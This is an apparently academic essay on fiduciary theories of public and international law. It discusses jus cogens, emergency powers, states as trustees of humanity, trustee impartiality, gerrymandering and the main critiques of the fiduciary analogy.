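The test does not come from any treaty or custom, so Ohlin (2018), in *In Praise of Jus Cogens' Conceptual Incoherence*, considers it a form of natural law, the view that reason and morality supply part of the law's content. He does not mean this as a criticism, because he doubts that jus cogens can have any other basis. If jus cogens rested on custom, states could in principle end the ban on genocide by committing genocide often enough.

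Ohlin illustrates the danger of relying on custom with *The Antelope* (1825), a US Supreme Court case about a slave ship that American officers had seized with some 280 Africans on board. Chief Justice Marshall accepted that the slave trade violated the law of nature, but held that it did not violate international law because states had long practised it.

Ohlin argues that lawyers accepted jus cogens after the Second World War only because they never settled where it came from. If they had recognised it as natural law, they would have dismissed it as philosophy, much as most of them dismissed the moral arguments for NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. He calls the pretence that jus cogens fitted the ordinary sources of law a "noble lie" that gave the world modern human rights law. Criddle and Fox-Decent had thought that confusion about its source held jus cogens back. Ohlin does not want the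 confusion to continue either. He thinks jus cogens is now secure enough for lawyers to be open about its basis, and he would like Criddle and Fox-Decent to be more open about the basis of their own theory.

His history is hard to test because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. In one footnote, he traces the phrase "positivization" of natural law to the jurist René-Jean Dupuy and the records of the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention. This counts somewhat against his history, because at least one person there seems to have understood what jus cogens was, and the conference still adopted it.

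Ohlin was writing in a *McGill Law Journal* symposium on Criddle and Fox-Decent's work, and they replied in the same issue. They sympathised with his view but said they had deliberately stayed out of debates about the ultimate nature of law. They hoped to persuade some legal positivists too, who could use the fiduciary test to judge whether a rule is good but not whether it is valid. That would win the theory more supporters but make it much weaker, because a test of merit alone cannot make a treaty void.

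### Suspending rights in an emergency

Human rights treaties let a state suspend some rights in an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, the emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the government must officially proclaim the emergency. The government must also tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it is suspending and why. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery.

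In *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law* (2012), Criddle and Fox-Decent reduce the law on emergencies to two questions, whether circumstances are dire enough to justify a state of emergency and, if so, whether each measure is strictly necessary to deal with it. They argue that the state's basic duty is to secure everyone's equal freedom. During an epidemic, it may have to close roads or ban meetings to do that. The duty that supports rights to movement and assembly can therefore also justify suspending them, but only as far as the emergency requires.

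After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 most of the judges in the House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency but still ruled against the government. Britain had left British suspects who posed a similar threat at liberty, so detaining the foreigners could not have been strictly necessary. The fiduciary theory leads to the same conclusion. Britain had power over the foreign suspects, so it owed a justification to them as well as to its own voters. It could hardly claim to act on the suspects' behalf while imposing a burden on them that it spared its citizens.

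Criddle and Fox-Decent also use the theory against Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt argued that no constitution can foresee every emergency, so the real sovereign is whoever decides when to set the law aside. On the fiduciary view, a state has emergency powers only because it holds them for its people, and it has no authority outside that duty. This answers Schmitt's theory well but helps less against a government that exaggerates a threat. The British case suggests that judges are reluctant to tell ministers there is no emergency, so they have to rely mainly on asking whether the government's measures are necessary.

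### Trustees of everyone

In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that every state is a fiduciary for the people under its power and, jointly with all other states, for humanity. The duty to humanity matters for someone like a woman who flees persecution and whom no other country will admit, because she may have no state that treats her as one of its own. Ohlin compares this view to a deal in which the international community leaves each state in charge of its territory, and the state must govern in the interests of both its people and humanity.

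The book applies this to refugees. International law divides the earth's surface among states, and it can claim to do so on everyone's behalf only if everyone has somewhere they can be without trespassing. Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude that the ban on returning refugees to persecution should count as jus cogens.

Criddle and Fox-Decent also apply the theory to a state that attacks an armed group in another country. They argue that the attacker is temporarily exercising the host state's powers, so it should respect the right to life as the host would and use the least harmful means available. This standard is stricter than the ordinary law of war, and Kimberley Trapp and Edmund Robinson objected in the symposium that it was unrealistic. Criddle and Fox-Decent replied that the United States had already used similar rules in its counterinsurgency operations.

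John Dehn, commenting on Criddle and Fox-Decent's 2009 summary, thought the analogy supported duties inside a state but not duties to outsiders. Extending it to outsiders is harder to justify, because Canada has power over a tourist in its police station but may have none over a refugee on another continent.

The Israeli jurist Eyal Benvenisti avoids this difficulty by starting from the effects of a state's decisions. Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) likens the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. States now live much closer together, and their decisions shape the lives of foreigners who have no say in them. He gives three grounds for saying that states owe these foreigners something, as Benvenisti explains in *AJIL Symposium* (2013):

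- Peoples cannot really govern themselves if outsiders' decisions control their lives.
- All individuals have equal moral worth, so a state must justify treating foreigners differently.
- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state must explain its exclusive use of part of it.

The duties Benvenisti derives are deliberately small. A state must consider foreigners' interests, let them be heard, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it must accommodate them even at some loss to itself. Suppose a country can release water from a dam in May or June with equal convenience, and only the May release would save a harvest in a country downstream. It must choose May. If June suited its own farmers much better, it would normally only have to listen. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, Benvenisti's research project found that the law already imposes some such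 duties, even if they are unacknowledged.

States might accept duties this light, but such duties are not much like a trustee's. The friend in charge of the boy's £300,000 would soon lose his position if he helped the boy only when it required no sacrifice.

### An old excuse for empire

Colonial powers also called themselves trustees. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that the earth belongs to mankind in general, and used this to justify European settlement on land that "savages" supposedly did not need. The governments that met in Berlin in 1885 to settle rules for taking African territory professed concern for the inhabitants' "moral and material well-being".

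Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, recounts this history but wants to keep the word "trustee". He argues that people have to rely on trustees when they cannot check on them, so trustees are inherently suspect and must prove that they have served the beneficiary. He thinks "stewardship" and "fiduciary obligations" are worse terms because they do not remind people of past abuse. He had also pointed out in 2013 that his theory gives foreigners a voice in a powerful state's decisions but does not give that state a right to intervene abroad. The 2013 reply is the better one. The Banabans had every reason to suspect the British officials who set their phosphate royalties, but their suspicion was of little use without a court that would act on it.

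Criddle and Fox-Decent are more exposed to the objection, because their theory authorises states to hold power as well as limiting how they use it. In the symposium, the international lawyer Frédéric Mégret asked who gains power when international law is viewed in private-law terms. A benevolent colonial governor or a considerate occupying army could apparently meet the theory's test just as well as an elected government. Mégret imagined the governed replying, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" He thought some people would rather be ruled badly by their own government than well by a foreign one. He also feared that powerful states would use the theory to question the sovereignty of weak ones.

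Criddle and Fox-Decent answered a similar complaint from Seth Davis about Indigenous peoples. They accepted that treating people well may not be enough to give a state legitimate authority if it gained power through aggression or colonial annexation. Conquest also violates their premise that no equal may dictate terms to another, which they call the ban on unilateralism. This deals with the considerate occupier, but who may rule then depends on the ban on unilateralism, which a lawyer could accept without thinking of states as fiduciaries.

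In *The Private Law State* (2018), Davis raises a more general difficulty. Private law rules fit a state worse as a theorist borrows more of them, but if she relies on general concepts instead, they settle less. Criddle and Fox-Decent replied that they had never claimed the bare concept of a fiduciary settles anything, and that they rely on a particular interpretation of it, based on the bans on domination and on using people merely as means. That is a fair account of their method, but it largely concedes Davis's point about the concept.

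### Prisoners without a court

A prisoner whose government tortures him cannot sue it in the International Court of Justice, which decides only disputes between states. Regional courts in Europe, Africa and the Americas can hear individuals' complaints against some governments, but Asia has no such court. Courts in other countries will often refuse to hear his case because foreign states are immune. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune in Italy from claims by victims of Nazi massacres and forced labour, even assuming that the crimes had violated jus cogens.

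Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope reluctantly concluded that the ban on torture isn't law, because what states do departs so far from what it requires. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that the ban exists for the prisoner's benefit, so the question is whether he has any reason to submit. He has none, so the order to torture him has no authority. This explains why the ban remains law, but it gives the prisoner no practical help.

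They also rely on Chimène Keitner's argument in the symposium that states accept a duty to justify themselves to one another. Her cases include NATO's bombing over Kosovo and Russia's intervention in Crimea, but Russia kept Crimea after giving its reasons. Leib and Galoob doubt that international law has a rigorous culture of justification. By Criddle's own republican standard, a prisoner whose government only has to explain itself to other governments is still subject to domination.

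### Cooperation and climate change

Criddle and Fox-Decent's later work has focused on what states owe one another. Their *Mandatory Multilateralism* (2019) argued that international law often requires states to join collective arrangements, and applied this to the South China Sea, the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and Bolivia's case against Chile over access to the Pacific. The International Court of Justice had held in 2018 that Chile had no obligation to negotiate such access, so at least that part of the argument had little support from the Court.

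Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, extend the claim to pandemics, shared rivers, pollution and other common concerns, even where no treaty requires cooperation. They reason that states are equals, so none may judge its own cause when its decisions affect another's rights. In a chapter on refugees, *A Massacre of Unspeakable Brutality*, they argue that each state must do its fair share to provide a decent safe harbour for people fleeing persecution. The book's index has entries for "joint stewardship" and for a duty to seek adjudication, but none for "fiduciary". A duty to take disputes to a court would help with the enforcement problem between states, but a tortured prisoner would still need another state to take up his case.

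Benvenisti's phrase has since appeared in an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The opinion, given on 23 July 2025, concerned climate change and answered questions that included the legal consequences for states that cause significant harm to the climate, according to the United Nations (2025). In discussing fairness between generations, the Court referred to the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, finds this strikingly similar to his own theory. He argues that trusteeship can also explain when states' obligations over greenhouse gas emissions arise, a question the Court left open.

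The Court's opinion supports Benvenisti less directly than the shared phrase suggests. The Court treats generations as trustees for people not yet born, while Benvenisti treats states as trustees and wrote mainly about their duties to foreigners alive today. The Court did require states to consider interests beyond their own borders, which is close to his minimal duties. But advisory opinions are not binding, as IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes, and the United Nations bodies that request them can decide whether to give them effect.

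## Loyalty to many people whose interests conflict, from 2011

A state that owes duties to its own people, to foreigners and to future generations will sometimes have to disappoint some of them. Private trustees have long faced the same problem, though usually with only a few beneficiaries and a fund whose value they can measure.

### A daughter's income and her father's grandchildren

CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard case. A man leaves money in trust to support his daughter (the "life tenant") until she dies, with the remainder going to his grandchildren. If the trustee puts a £500,000 fund into bonds that pay 5%, the daughter gets £25,000 a year, but after twenty years of 3% inflation the £500,000 left for the grandchildren is worth only about £277,000 in today's money. If he buys shares that pay 2% and grow by 4% a year, the daughter starts on £10,000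 a year, but after twenty years the grandchildren get nearly £1.1 million, before adjusting for inflation.

The trustee owes loyalty to all the beneficiaries, but no single investment is best for all of them. The American Restatement of trust law, as quoted by Stimmel Law, calls such interests "almost inherently in competition". The law therefore imposes a duty of impartiality, also called the even-hand duty. The Arizona Legislature's *14-10803. Impartiality* requires a trustee to act impartially, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests", but does not fix anyone's share. Faegre Drinker's *Helping Trustees Avoid Liability* advises trustees to use the same process for every beneficiary, even if the amounts differ, and to record their reasons. It also suggests a unitrust, which would pay the daughter a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year. At 4%, she would receive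 £20,000 in the first year, and both she and the grandchildren would gain if the fund grew.

An English case shows how much discretion trustees have when beneficiaries' interests conflict. Georgina Nestle inherited a family fund worth about £269,000 in 1986 and claimed that it would have been worth more than £1 million if the bank had invested it properly since 1922. The bank had put much of the money into government bonds, partly because they saved tax for life tenants who lived abroad. The trial judge, Leonard Hoffmann, said that trustees must act fairly but have a wide discretion. They could consider a life tenant's need for income, or the fact that the settlor had known her and hardly knew the people who would inherit after her. The Court of Appeal criticised the bank in 1992, but Nestle still lost because she could not prove that its mistakes had caused her any loss.

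### Pensioners, bondholders and the fund itself

Pension trustees may have thousands of beneficiaries. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), the trustees of a scheme with a large surplus used it to cut contributions and improve benefits for people still at work, but gave nothing extra to those who had already retired. The Ombudsman thought this was partial. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that trustees with a discretion may prefer some members to others, provided they use the power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not.

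Government pension schemes make it harder to say who the beneficiaries are. A retired teacher with a fixed pension of $30,000 gets that amount whether the fund earns 3% or 9%, and taxpayers usually cover a shortfall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Public Pension Funds Should Still Put Beneficiaries First* (2025) responds to two professors, Fisch and Schwartz, who conclude from this that managers should owe their duties to the fund itself, which would let them consider employees, taxpayers and local communities as well as pensioners. *Public Wealth Maximization* goes further and argues that trustees owe their duties to the public, including future taxpayers. The economics are sound, but a teacher who spent thirty years earning that pension has good reason to want a trustee who isn't also looking after taxpayers.

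Company law took a similar approach long ago. A director generally owes loyalty to the company, a separate legal person, rather than to each of the shareholders and lenders whose interests conflict. In 2007 investors offered to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, at a premium of about 40% to its share price. The deal would have greatly increased Bell Canada's debt, and its existing bonds lost about a fifth of their value. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the bondholders in 2008. It held that the directors had to treat them fairly but owed their duty of loyalty to the corporation, and could approve a deal that left some people worse off.

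In all these cases the duty mostly controls how the fiduciary decides. Criddle (2017), in *The Method In Fiduciary Law's Mixed Messages*, observes that American courts rarely set aside a fiduciary's decision without an unauthorised conflict of interest or a flagrant abuse. *Trusts* (2021), an article on charity trustees, warns that it is dangerous for courts to call good-faith, reasonable decisions right or wrong. A judge can much more easily tell whether the trustee considered the grandchildren than whether the trustee should have given them another £50,000.

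### Why Alberta's government was not a fiduciary

In *Alberta v. Elder Advocates*, the 2011 care-home case, the Supreme Court of Canada mostly refused to impose even this flexible duty on governments. Residents had to pay for their housing and meals, while the province paid for medical care. After Johanna Darwish died, her son learned from the local health authority that about two-thirds of her monthly charge had been for a "care component". He and the other claimants alleged that the province had raised the maximum charge in 2003 knowing that homes used the money to subsidise care.

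The Supreme Court of Canada made each part of its general test (the undertaking, the defined class and the interest at stake) harder to meet when the defendant is a government. A statute must clearly support the undertaking, and a mere power to affect someone is not enough. The claimants must show that the government put their interests ahead of everyone else's. The interest at stake must be a specific private-law right that they already fully hold, such as property, and not access to a benefit scheme. The government's control over that interest must also be close to direct administration.

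Chief Justice McLachlin reasoned that a government has to divide limited money among groups with equally valid claims, and could not do so if it owed one of them undivided loyalty. Nor could it owe such loyalty to the public at large, because nobody can put everyone's interests ahead of everyone else's. She accepted some exceptions, including Indigenous land and money that the government managed for disabled veterans. The Court struck out the residents' claims for breach of fiduciary duty, negligence and bad faith before trial. It let them continue with claims for unjust enrichment and discrimination, so they could still try to recover the money.

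The decision is sensible about health budgets, but its reasoning would also exclude some accepted fiduciary duties. A trustee for the daughter and the grandchildren does not forsake either for the other, and the same Court had held in *Wewaykum* that the Crown owed duties to two bands who each wanted the other's reserve. Conflict among beneficiaries therefore cannot by itself rule out a fiduciary duty. The more important difference is that a pension trustee can ignore everyone outside the scheme, while almost nobody falls outside a government's responsibility. Williams (2024), in *The Harm in the Fiduciary Myth*, and Davis conclude that this difference defeats the theory.

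### Fairness and reasonableness

Fox-Decent and Criddle think that when there are many beneficiaries, such as a whole public, loyalty becomes duties of fairness and reasonableness. Fairness means being even-handed between people, and reasonableness means taking proper account of what each has at stake. Together they apply the even-hand duty on a larger scale. Criddle had already found such duties in American administrative law, as due process and the ban on arbitrary decisions.

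International human rights law supplies a method for applying these duties. As Criddle and Fox-Decent describe it, a court first asks whether the state has infringed a right. If it has, the state must show that it tried to limit the harm and that the infringement is a proportionate way to reach a public end. Its justification must take account of the people who lose as well as the public, but the court does not require the best possible outcome.

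Criddle and Fox-Decent also deny that an official needs the right private motives. They see no breach when a fiduciary serves a beneficiary well because the two share a religion. This makes the duty workable for a large agency, whose staff have varied motives. But the duty then depends on somebody testing the official's stated reasons, and the official may have a stake in the result.

### Legislators who draw their own districts

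American state legislators commonly draw the districts where they seek re-election. In *Politicians as Fiduciaries* (2013), Rave argued that courts should treat this as self-dealing and borrow a remedy from company law. If a director sells his own land to the company and someone challenges the sale, a judge examines the price and the bargaining, but usually defers if disinterested directors or shareholders approved the sale. Rave would have courts scrutinise maps drawn by legislators and defer to those drawn by independent commissions. Judges are poor at deciding where a boundary should run, but they can tell whether the person drawing it was independent. The threat of close review would also give legislators a reason to hand the job to a commission.

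Rave (2017) put the argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brief of Professor D. Theodore Rave as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a dispute over Wisconsin's legislative map. He contended that legislators with a conflict of interest should bear the burden of proving their map fair, as a conflicted director must, and that challengers should not have to prove it unfair. The Court sent the case back in 2018 because the challengers had not shown standing. In 2019 it held five to four, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, that federal courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims.

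In *Translating Fiduciary Principles Into Public Law*, Leib, Ponet and Serota (2013) had already doubted that the remedy would carry over. They imagine Assemblywoman X, one of 150 members of New York's lower house, who votes on the boundaries of District 77. They think the state's interests come before her constituents' when the two conflict. It is then hard to call her disloyal for supporting a plan she believes is best for New York, even if it also benefits her.

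They add that two constitutions authorise her to draw districts, much as a company's charter may let directors set their own pay. Even if she has a conflict, the other 149 members have no direct interest in District 77, so their approval should cure it. In most states the governor must approve the plan too. State legislators do not run in the congressional districts they draw, so drawing them involves no direct self-dealing. The political parties are more to blame, and they are probably not fiduciaries.

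Their best point is the one about parties. X's sincerity would not excuse her in private law, because a trustee who buys the cottage from the fund is not excused by believing the price is fair. Permission to set one's own pay does not rule out review either, since Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2017 that directors who use a general discretion to pay themselves may have to prove the awards fair. The 149 other members also have an interest, since they are voting on their own districts in the same bill.

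Leib, Ponet and Serota also worry that judges have partisan loyalties, and that close judicial supervision could displace elections, newspapers and other ways of keeping politicians honest. They suggest that judicial restraint might push voters to demand reform. Rave defends the proposal in *Institutional Competence in Fiduciary Government*, but Velasco (2021), in *Fiduciary Judgment Rules*, also thinks the company-law model does not work for politicians.

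California had an independent commission of the kind Rave favours. In November 2025 its voters replaced the commission's congressional map, until the end of the decade, with one drawn to help Democrats, in response to a Texas map that helped Republicans. In a company, a vote of disinterested shareholders can cure a director's conflict of interest. But many of these voters were not disinterested, because they wanted their party to win as much as the politicians did, and the Californians the change hurt were a minority of the electorate. An independent decision-maker removes the conflict between officials and the public but not the conflicts within the public, since a commission would still have to decide whose town to split.

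### A reservoir and a thousand households

Suppose a public authority with no stake in the matter can release water from a reservoir. The release would save 900 households £1,000 each and cost 100 other households £6,000 each in flood damage. The savings come to £900,000 and the damage to £600,000, so the net gain is £300,000.

An official who maximises the sum, or a program that adds up people's preferences, would open the gates. The 900 would probably vote to open them too. Rave (2016) points out that company law requires majority shareholders to consider the minority's interests when they vote, but doesn't require them to give up their own. This duty would restrain voters who wanted to exploit the 100, but the 900 only want the water.

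Strict loyalty to each household, of the kind a solicitor owes a client, can't settle whether to open the gates, because a fiduciary for one of the 100 would keep them shut and a fiduciary for one of the 900 would open them. Doing nothing isn't a safe choice, because a trustee can breach his duty by leaving money idle.

A fair process would require the authority to hear both groups, exclude any official who owns a house in either, look for alternatives and publish its reasons, but it might still lead to either result. Criddle and Fox-Decent's test of proportionality could affect which one the authority chooses. Suppose a slower release would save the 900 only £600 each and cost the 100 only £2,500 each. The total gain falls to £290,000, so someone maximising the sum would still prefer the fast release. An authority that has to limit the harm could well choose the slow one, since it spares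 each of the 100 households £3,500 and reduces the total gain by only £10,000.

The authority could use the fast release and compensate the 100 households in full by collecting the £600,000 from the 900 that gain. Each of the 900 would pay about £667 and keep about £333, and the 100 would end up where they started. The 100 might reasonably ask for more, since the scheme cannot go ahead without flooding them. Sharing the net gain equally would give each of the 1,000 households £300.

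| Decision | Each of the 900 | Each of the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Release without compensation | +£1,000 | −£6,000 | +£300,000 |
| Release with full compensation | +£333 | £0 | +£300,000 |
| Release with the gain shared equally | +£300 | +£300 | +£300,000 |

Compensation comes closest to loyalty to every household, because nobody loses and most people gain. Economists often use a weaker test, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. The release passes this test even if the 100 get nothing, but a fiduciary could hardly justify flooding a family's home on the grounds that someone could have paid them.

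Courts sometimes do order payment. In the 1990s the US Army Corps of Engineers changed its water releases from a dam to give farmers a longer harvest, and the flooding killed timber on land owned by Arkansas's wildlife agency. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that even temporary flooding can be a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The agency kept an award of about $5.7 million without having to show that the Corps was its fiduciary. The First Nation in *Southwind*, whose land was also flooded, was entitled to a more generous measure of compensation because it was owed a fiduciary duty.

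Full compensation is also difficult in practice. A household that saves only £500 would be worse off if it paid £667. The 100 have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and if the authority believed claims averaging more than £9,000, it would wrongly abandon the release. No payment could fully compensate for some losses, such as a death.

### People the authority cannot ask

The example assumes that the authority knows who the thousand households are and that they all count equally. Suppose instead that the release weakens a riverbank and will cost 100 households £20,000 each in fifty years. Officials usually discount future costs. At 3% a year, that £2 million of damage counts as about £456,000 today, which is less than the £900,000 saving. At 1% it counts as about £1.2 million, which is more than the saving, so the release should not go ahead. Neither the even-hand duty nor proportionality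 determines which rate officials should use.

Private law can protect people who do not yet exist. A settlor can say which descendants will benefit, and a court can appoint somebody to represent them. But *Reclaiming Fiduciary Duty Balance* (2011) argues that pension managers' focus on prudence has undermined fairness between generations. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) describes a newer difficulty for trustees, who may find that an embryo is a beneficiary as some American states move towards treating embryos as legal persons. A government has no settlor to specify which future people it should consider, or how much weight to give them.

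*Fiduciary Governance* argues that many fiduciaries, such as the trustees of a charity, serve an abstract purpose instead of particular people, so nobody has to specify the beneficiaries. An authority whose purpose is "flood safety" would know what to do about the riverbank. An authority whose purpose is the public good, however, would still have to decide whose good that includes.

If the 100 households live across a border, Benvenisti's minimal duties would require the authority to hear them, but it would not normally have to give up the saving or pay for the damage. Criddle and Fox-Decent's duty to humanity suggests that these households count for something, but it does not specify how to weigh a foreign household's £6,000 against a citizen's £1,000.

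The authority may also be wrong about people close by. Suppose twenty of the 100 households never answer its letters, and it assumes that they too would lose £6,000 each. If nine of them keep equipment in the basement and would lose £40,000 each, the extra damage is £306,000, which is enough to make the release do more harm than good.

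## The case against treating public law as fiduciary, 2014 to 2024

Davis argued in *The false promise of fiduciary government* (2014) that public law has no workable standard for telling a loyal mistake from a disloyal one. A judge would need such a standard to review, for example, the decision of a flood authority that guessed wrong about twenty silent households but may still have done its best for them. Other critics followed with different objections, some to the word "fiduciary", some to the analogy with private law, and some mainly to enforcement by judges. These differences matter because a critic could be right about the courts without refuting the moral claim that people who hold power over others must use it for those others' good.

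### Beneficiaries without a common interest

Davis is thinking of a trustee who manages investments. In a sentence that Leib and Galoob quote, he writes that trust law relies on "a discrete class of beneficiaries" whose interests a court can discover, and he sees "no real analogue in public law". A judge can ask whether a prudent investor would have bought those shares with the boy's £300,000, but has no similar test for a school budget because voters disagree about what the schools are for. Davis also argues that judges lack the authority to impose broad duties of loyalty on government, since he finds no sign that either the founders or Congress intended it.

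Davis also cites experience. He accepts the honest services law where it punished naked self-dealing, partly because only the Justice Department could bring a case. He thinks the trouble began in the 1970s, when prosecutors started to charge abstract disloyalty. The narrower STOCK Act of 2012 made clear that the ban on insider trading covers members of Congress and other officials, and required them to disclose their finances. Congress postponed the reporting rules three times, and a court temporarily blocked the Act on privacy grounds. It is also hard to say which political news matters enough to a share price for the ban to apply. Davis's main example of a broad duty is the federal trust for Native peoples, which he thinks has gone badly.

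This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the trouble over the STOCK Act concerned the disclosure of officials' private finances, and Congress could ban the trading without requiring that disclosure. The tribes often lost because judges refused to hold the government to ordinary trust law, as in *Jicarilla*. Those losses could be an argument for enforcing the duty properly. Davis can answer that judges will usually be unwilling to enforce it when the trustee is their own government, and the tribes' cases give him considerable support.

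Davis's point about competence is strong where judges decide whether a government served the public well, as the House of Lords did with the wages Poplar's council paid, but weak where they ask only whether an official used a power for herself or her party, as in *Porter v Magill*. *Fiduciary Governance* suggests a different reply, that a fiduciary can serve a purpose without any identified beneficiary. But "the public good" is too vague a purpose to help a judge any more than a vague class of people would. Davis concedes that his objection about authority does not arise where Congress has imposed the duty itself.

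By 2018 Davis was more willing to see some use in the comparison. *The Private Law State* gives a "qualified defense" of thinking about the state in private-law terms. American courts apply private law directly when the government owns land or signs a contract, though with exceptions. For example, someone who occupies a neighbour's field for long enough may become its owner, but usually not if the field belongs to the government. Copying private doctrine into politics is harder, because each private duty comes with its own rules about who can sue and what a court can order. The trustee in *Keech v. Sandford* only had to hand over a lease and the profits. If a court applied the same rule to a legislator who voted for a tax cut that benefited her, it might have to cancel the tax cut for everyone.

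Davis thinks private law is still worth studying for its habits of argument, since lawyers settle a dispute between two particular people by appealing to principles that apply to everyone. He also sees value in Criddle and Fox-Decent's moral case against rulers who place sovereignty beyond the law. But he rejects the idea that fiduciary concepts can determine the answers to disputed questions. People also disagree about what private law is for, and a theorist who borrows from it takes on those disagreements.

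### How a fiduciary has to think

Leib and Galoob are friendlier critics, and Leib had helped to develop a fiduciary theory of judging. They think the comparison works only in the parts of public law whose rules share three features they find in fiduciary norms. Such norms govern how people deliberate, require them to act for the right reasons ("conscientiousness") and require them to keep up with the beneficiary's changing interests ("robustness").

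Leib and Galoob take most of their examples of these features from medicine. In one, a surgeon who has botched every previous operation of the same kind cuts the right tendon by a lucky guess. Criminal law does not punish incompetence that never showed itself, but they think a fiduciary who worked like this would already have failed the patient. In another version, the surgeon writes down a firm plan to cut the wrong tendon. Writing the plan comes too early to count as a criminal attempt, but they think she has already betrayed the patient. They also describe a researcher who treats a patient for malaria and avoids checking the sample for another parasite because she would have to treat it if she found it. She keeps to her contract but fails the test of robustness.

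Judging passes all three tests. Suppose a judge agrees to reduce a gun charge as a favour to a colleague, for a defendant whom a campaign donor wants to help. Even if the law supported the reduction, she has done wrong by deciding before she heard the case. Leib and Galoob argue that theories concerned with outcomes, among which they include Ronald Dworkin's and Richard Posner's, cannot easily explain why this is wrong.

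Government agencies are a harder case. Leib and Galoob imagine a statute that favours granting most applications for some kind of relief. The agency throws two dice for each applicant and refuses if the total is a prime number. On average it would grant 21 of every 36 applications, consistent with the statute, but without anyone considering them. Leib and Galoob think this is clearly illegitimate. Vermeule, whose theory they treat as the main rival, judges agencies by results and accepts random choice once an agency has exhausted the genuine reasons for choosing.

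The Supreme Court seemed to support the fiduciary view in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency had decided to regulate power plants' emissions without considering the cost. Its own analysis put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, but the Court ruled against the agency because it had not relied on that analysis when it made the decision. However, courts seldom make an agency revisit an old rule when the facts change, so it is doubtful that administrative law demands the robustness expected of a fiduciary. Leib and Galoob also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Leib and Galoob call the fiduciary theory of administration an open question.

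In their view, international law fails the tests because it governs how states behave. For example, a government that stops torturing prisoners only to win a trade deal has complied with the ban on torture.

Criddle and Fox-Decent replied in October 2016 that these tests do not fit private fiduciary law either. The economic approach, which dominates American scholarship on trusts and companies, treats fiduciary duties as default contract terms that protect people from harmful self-dealing. Matthew Conaglen thinks the duties exist to remove distractions from the rest of the fiduciary's job. Neither account depends on what a trustee was thinking. Stephen Smith adds that the law can make strangers fiduciaries at once, before any loyalty could have developed between them. Criddle and Fox-Decent judge officials by whether they can justify a decision publicly, and states are asked to do this in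 human rights review.

Criddle and Fox-Decent cite a problem raised by Andrew Gold. If a loyal official must act solely because of the beneficiary's interests, an official who pays a pension because the law requires it is acting for the wrong reason. They also complain of a double standard, since rival theories based on outcomes exist for both judges and agencies, yet Leib and Galoob call the question open only for agencies. Leib and Galoob had already partly answered this complaint, because they thought lawyers roughly agree about what judges ought to do but not about what administrators should.

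In private law, a fiduciary's state of mind matters in some cases and not in others. The trustee in *Keech* lost the lease whatever he was thinking, but the friend who favoured the eldest grandchild in return for a loan broke the law only because of his purpose. A trustee caught with a plan like the surgeon's might owe no money, although a court could well remove him. Leib and Galoob describe a good fiduciary better than they describe what courts require, so an area of law can fail their tests and still have some use for fiduciary ideas.

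### Duties unlike a trustee's

Endicott begins, "All public power is held and exercised in trust", but then denies that this trust is fiduciary. In his view, officials must act for the public good, meaning the good of a community. A museum curator has to put her own interests aside, but the museum has no interest separate from the public's. He examines several kinds of public duty to show that most of them are little like a trustee's.

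In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a public board tried to stop the flooding on Kent's farm so carelessly that the land stayed under water for six months instead of a few days. The House of Lords held that the board would have been liable only for making things worse. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court took a similar view of police who had responded carelessly to an emergency call from a woman whose former partner then killed her. Endicott defends both rulings, arguing that Parliament created these services for the public good and that a board liable for every careless failure to help might help fewer farmers.

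The ban on torture is even less like a trustee's duty, because an officer can obey it without caring about the prisoner's good. The duty not to deport someone to a country where he would face torture is closer, since the state has to look out for him. A welfare office that pays a fixed benefit is only paying what it owes, but one with discretion over housing has to consider the applicant's good. Even so, the state's duty depends on the applicant's need and the state's resources, and a private person does not become a trustee merely because somebody needs what he could provide.

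One of Endicott's examples is a man planning a murder. The police should oppose him rather than serve him. At his trial, the jury must judge him fairly but should give no weight to his interest in being acquitted. Once he is in prison, the authorities are responsible for his food, his safety and, to some extent, his privacy. Endicott accepts that some of these duties are fiduciary.

As he acknowledges, this variety does not by itself refute the theory, since a solicitor also owes clients some duties that are not fiduciary. The flood case may be the least useful to him because it concerns compensation for carelessness, while a fiduciary's distinguishing duty is loyalty. If the board had left the farm under water because its chairman hoped to buy it cheaply, Kent's complaint would look much like one against a trustee, and a court could act on it under the proper-purposes rule.

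Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a burglar depends on the laws he breaks, and they can say the same of a murderer. But Endicott warns that the theory may become impossible to disagree with, because "Everything, after all, is somewhat like everything else." If the state acts on people's behalf even when it arrests, taxes and imprisons them, calling it a fiduciary rules out much less than calling a trustee one.

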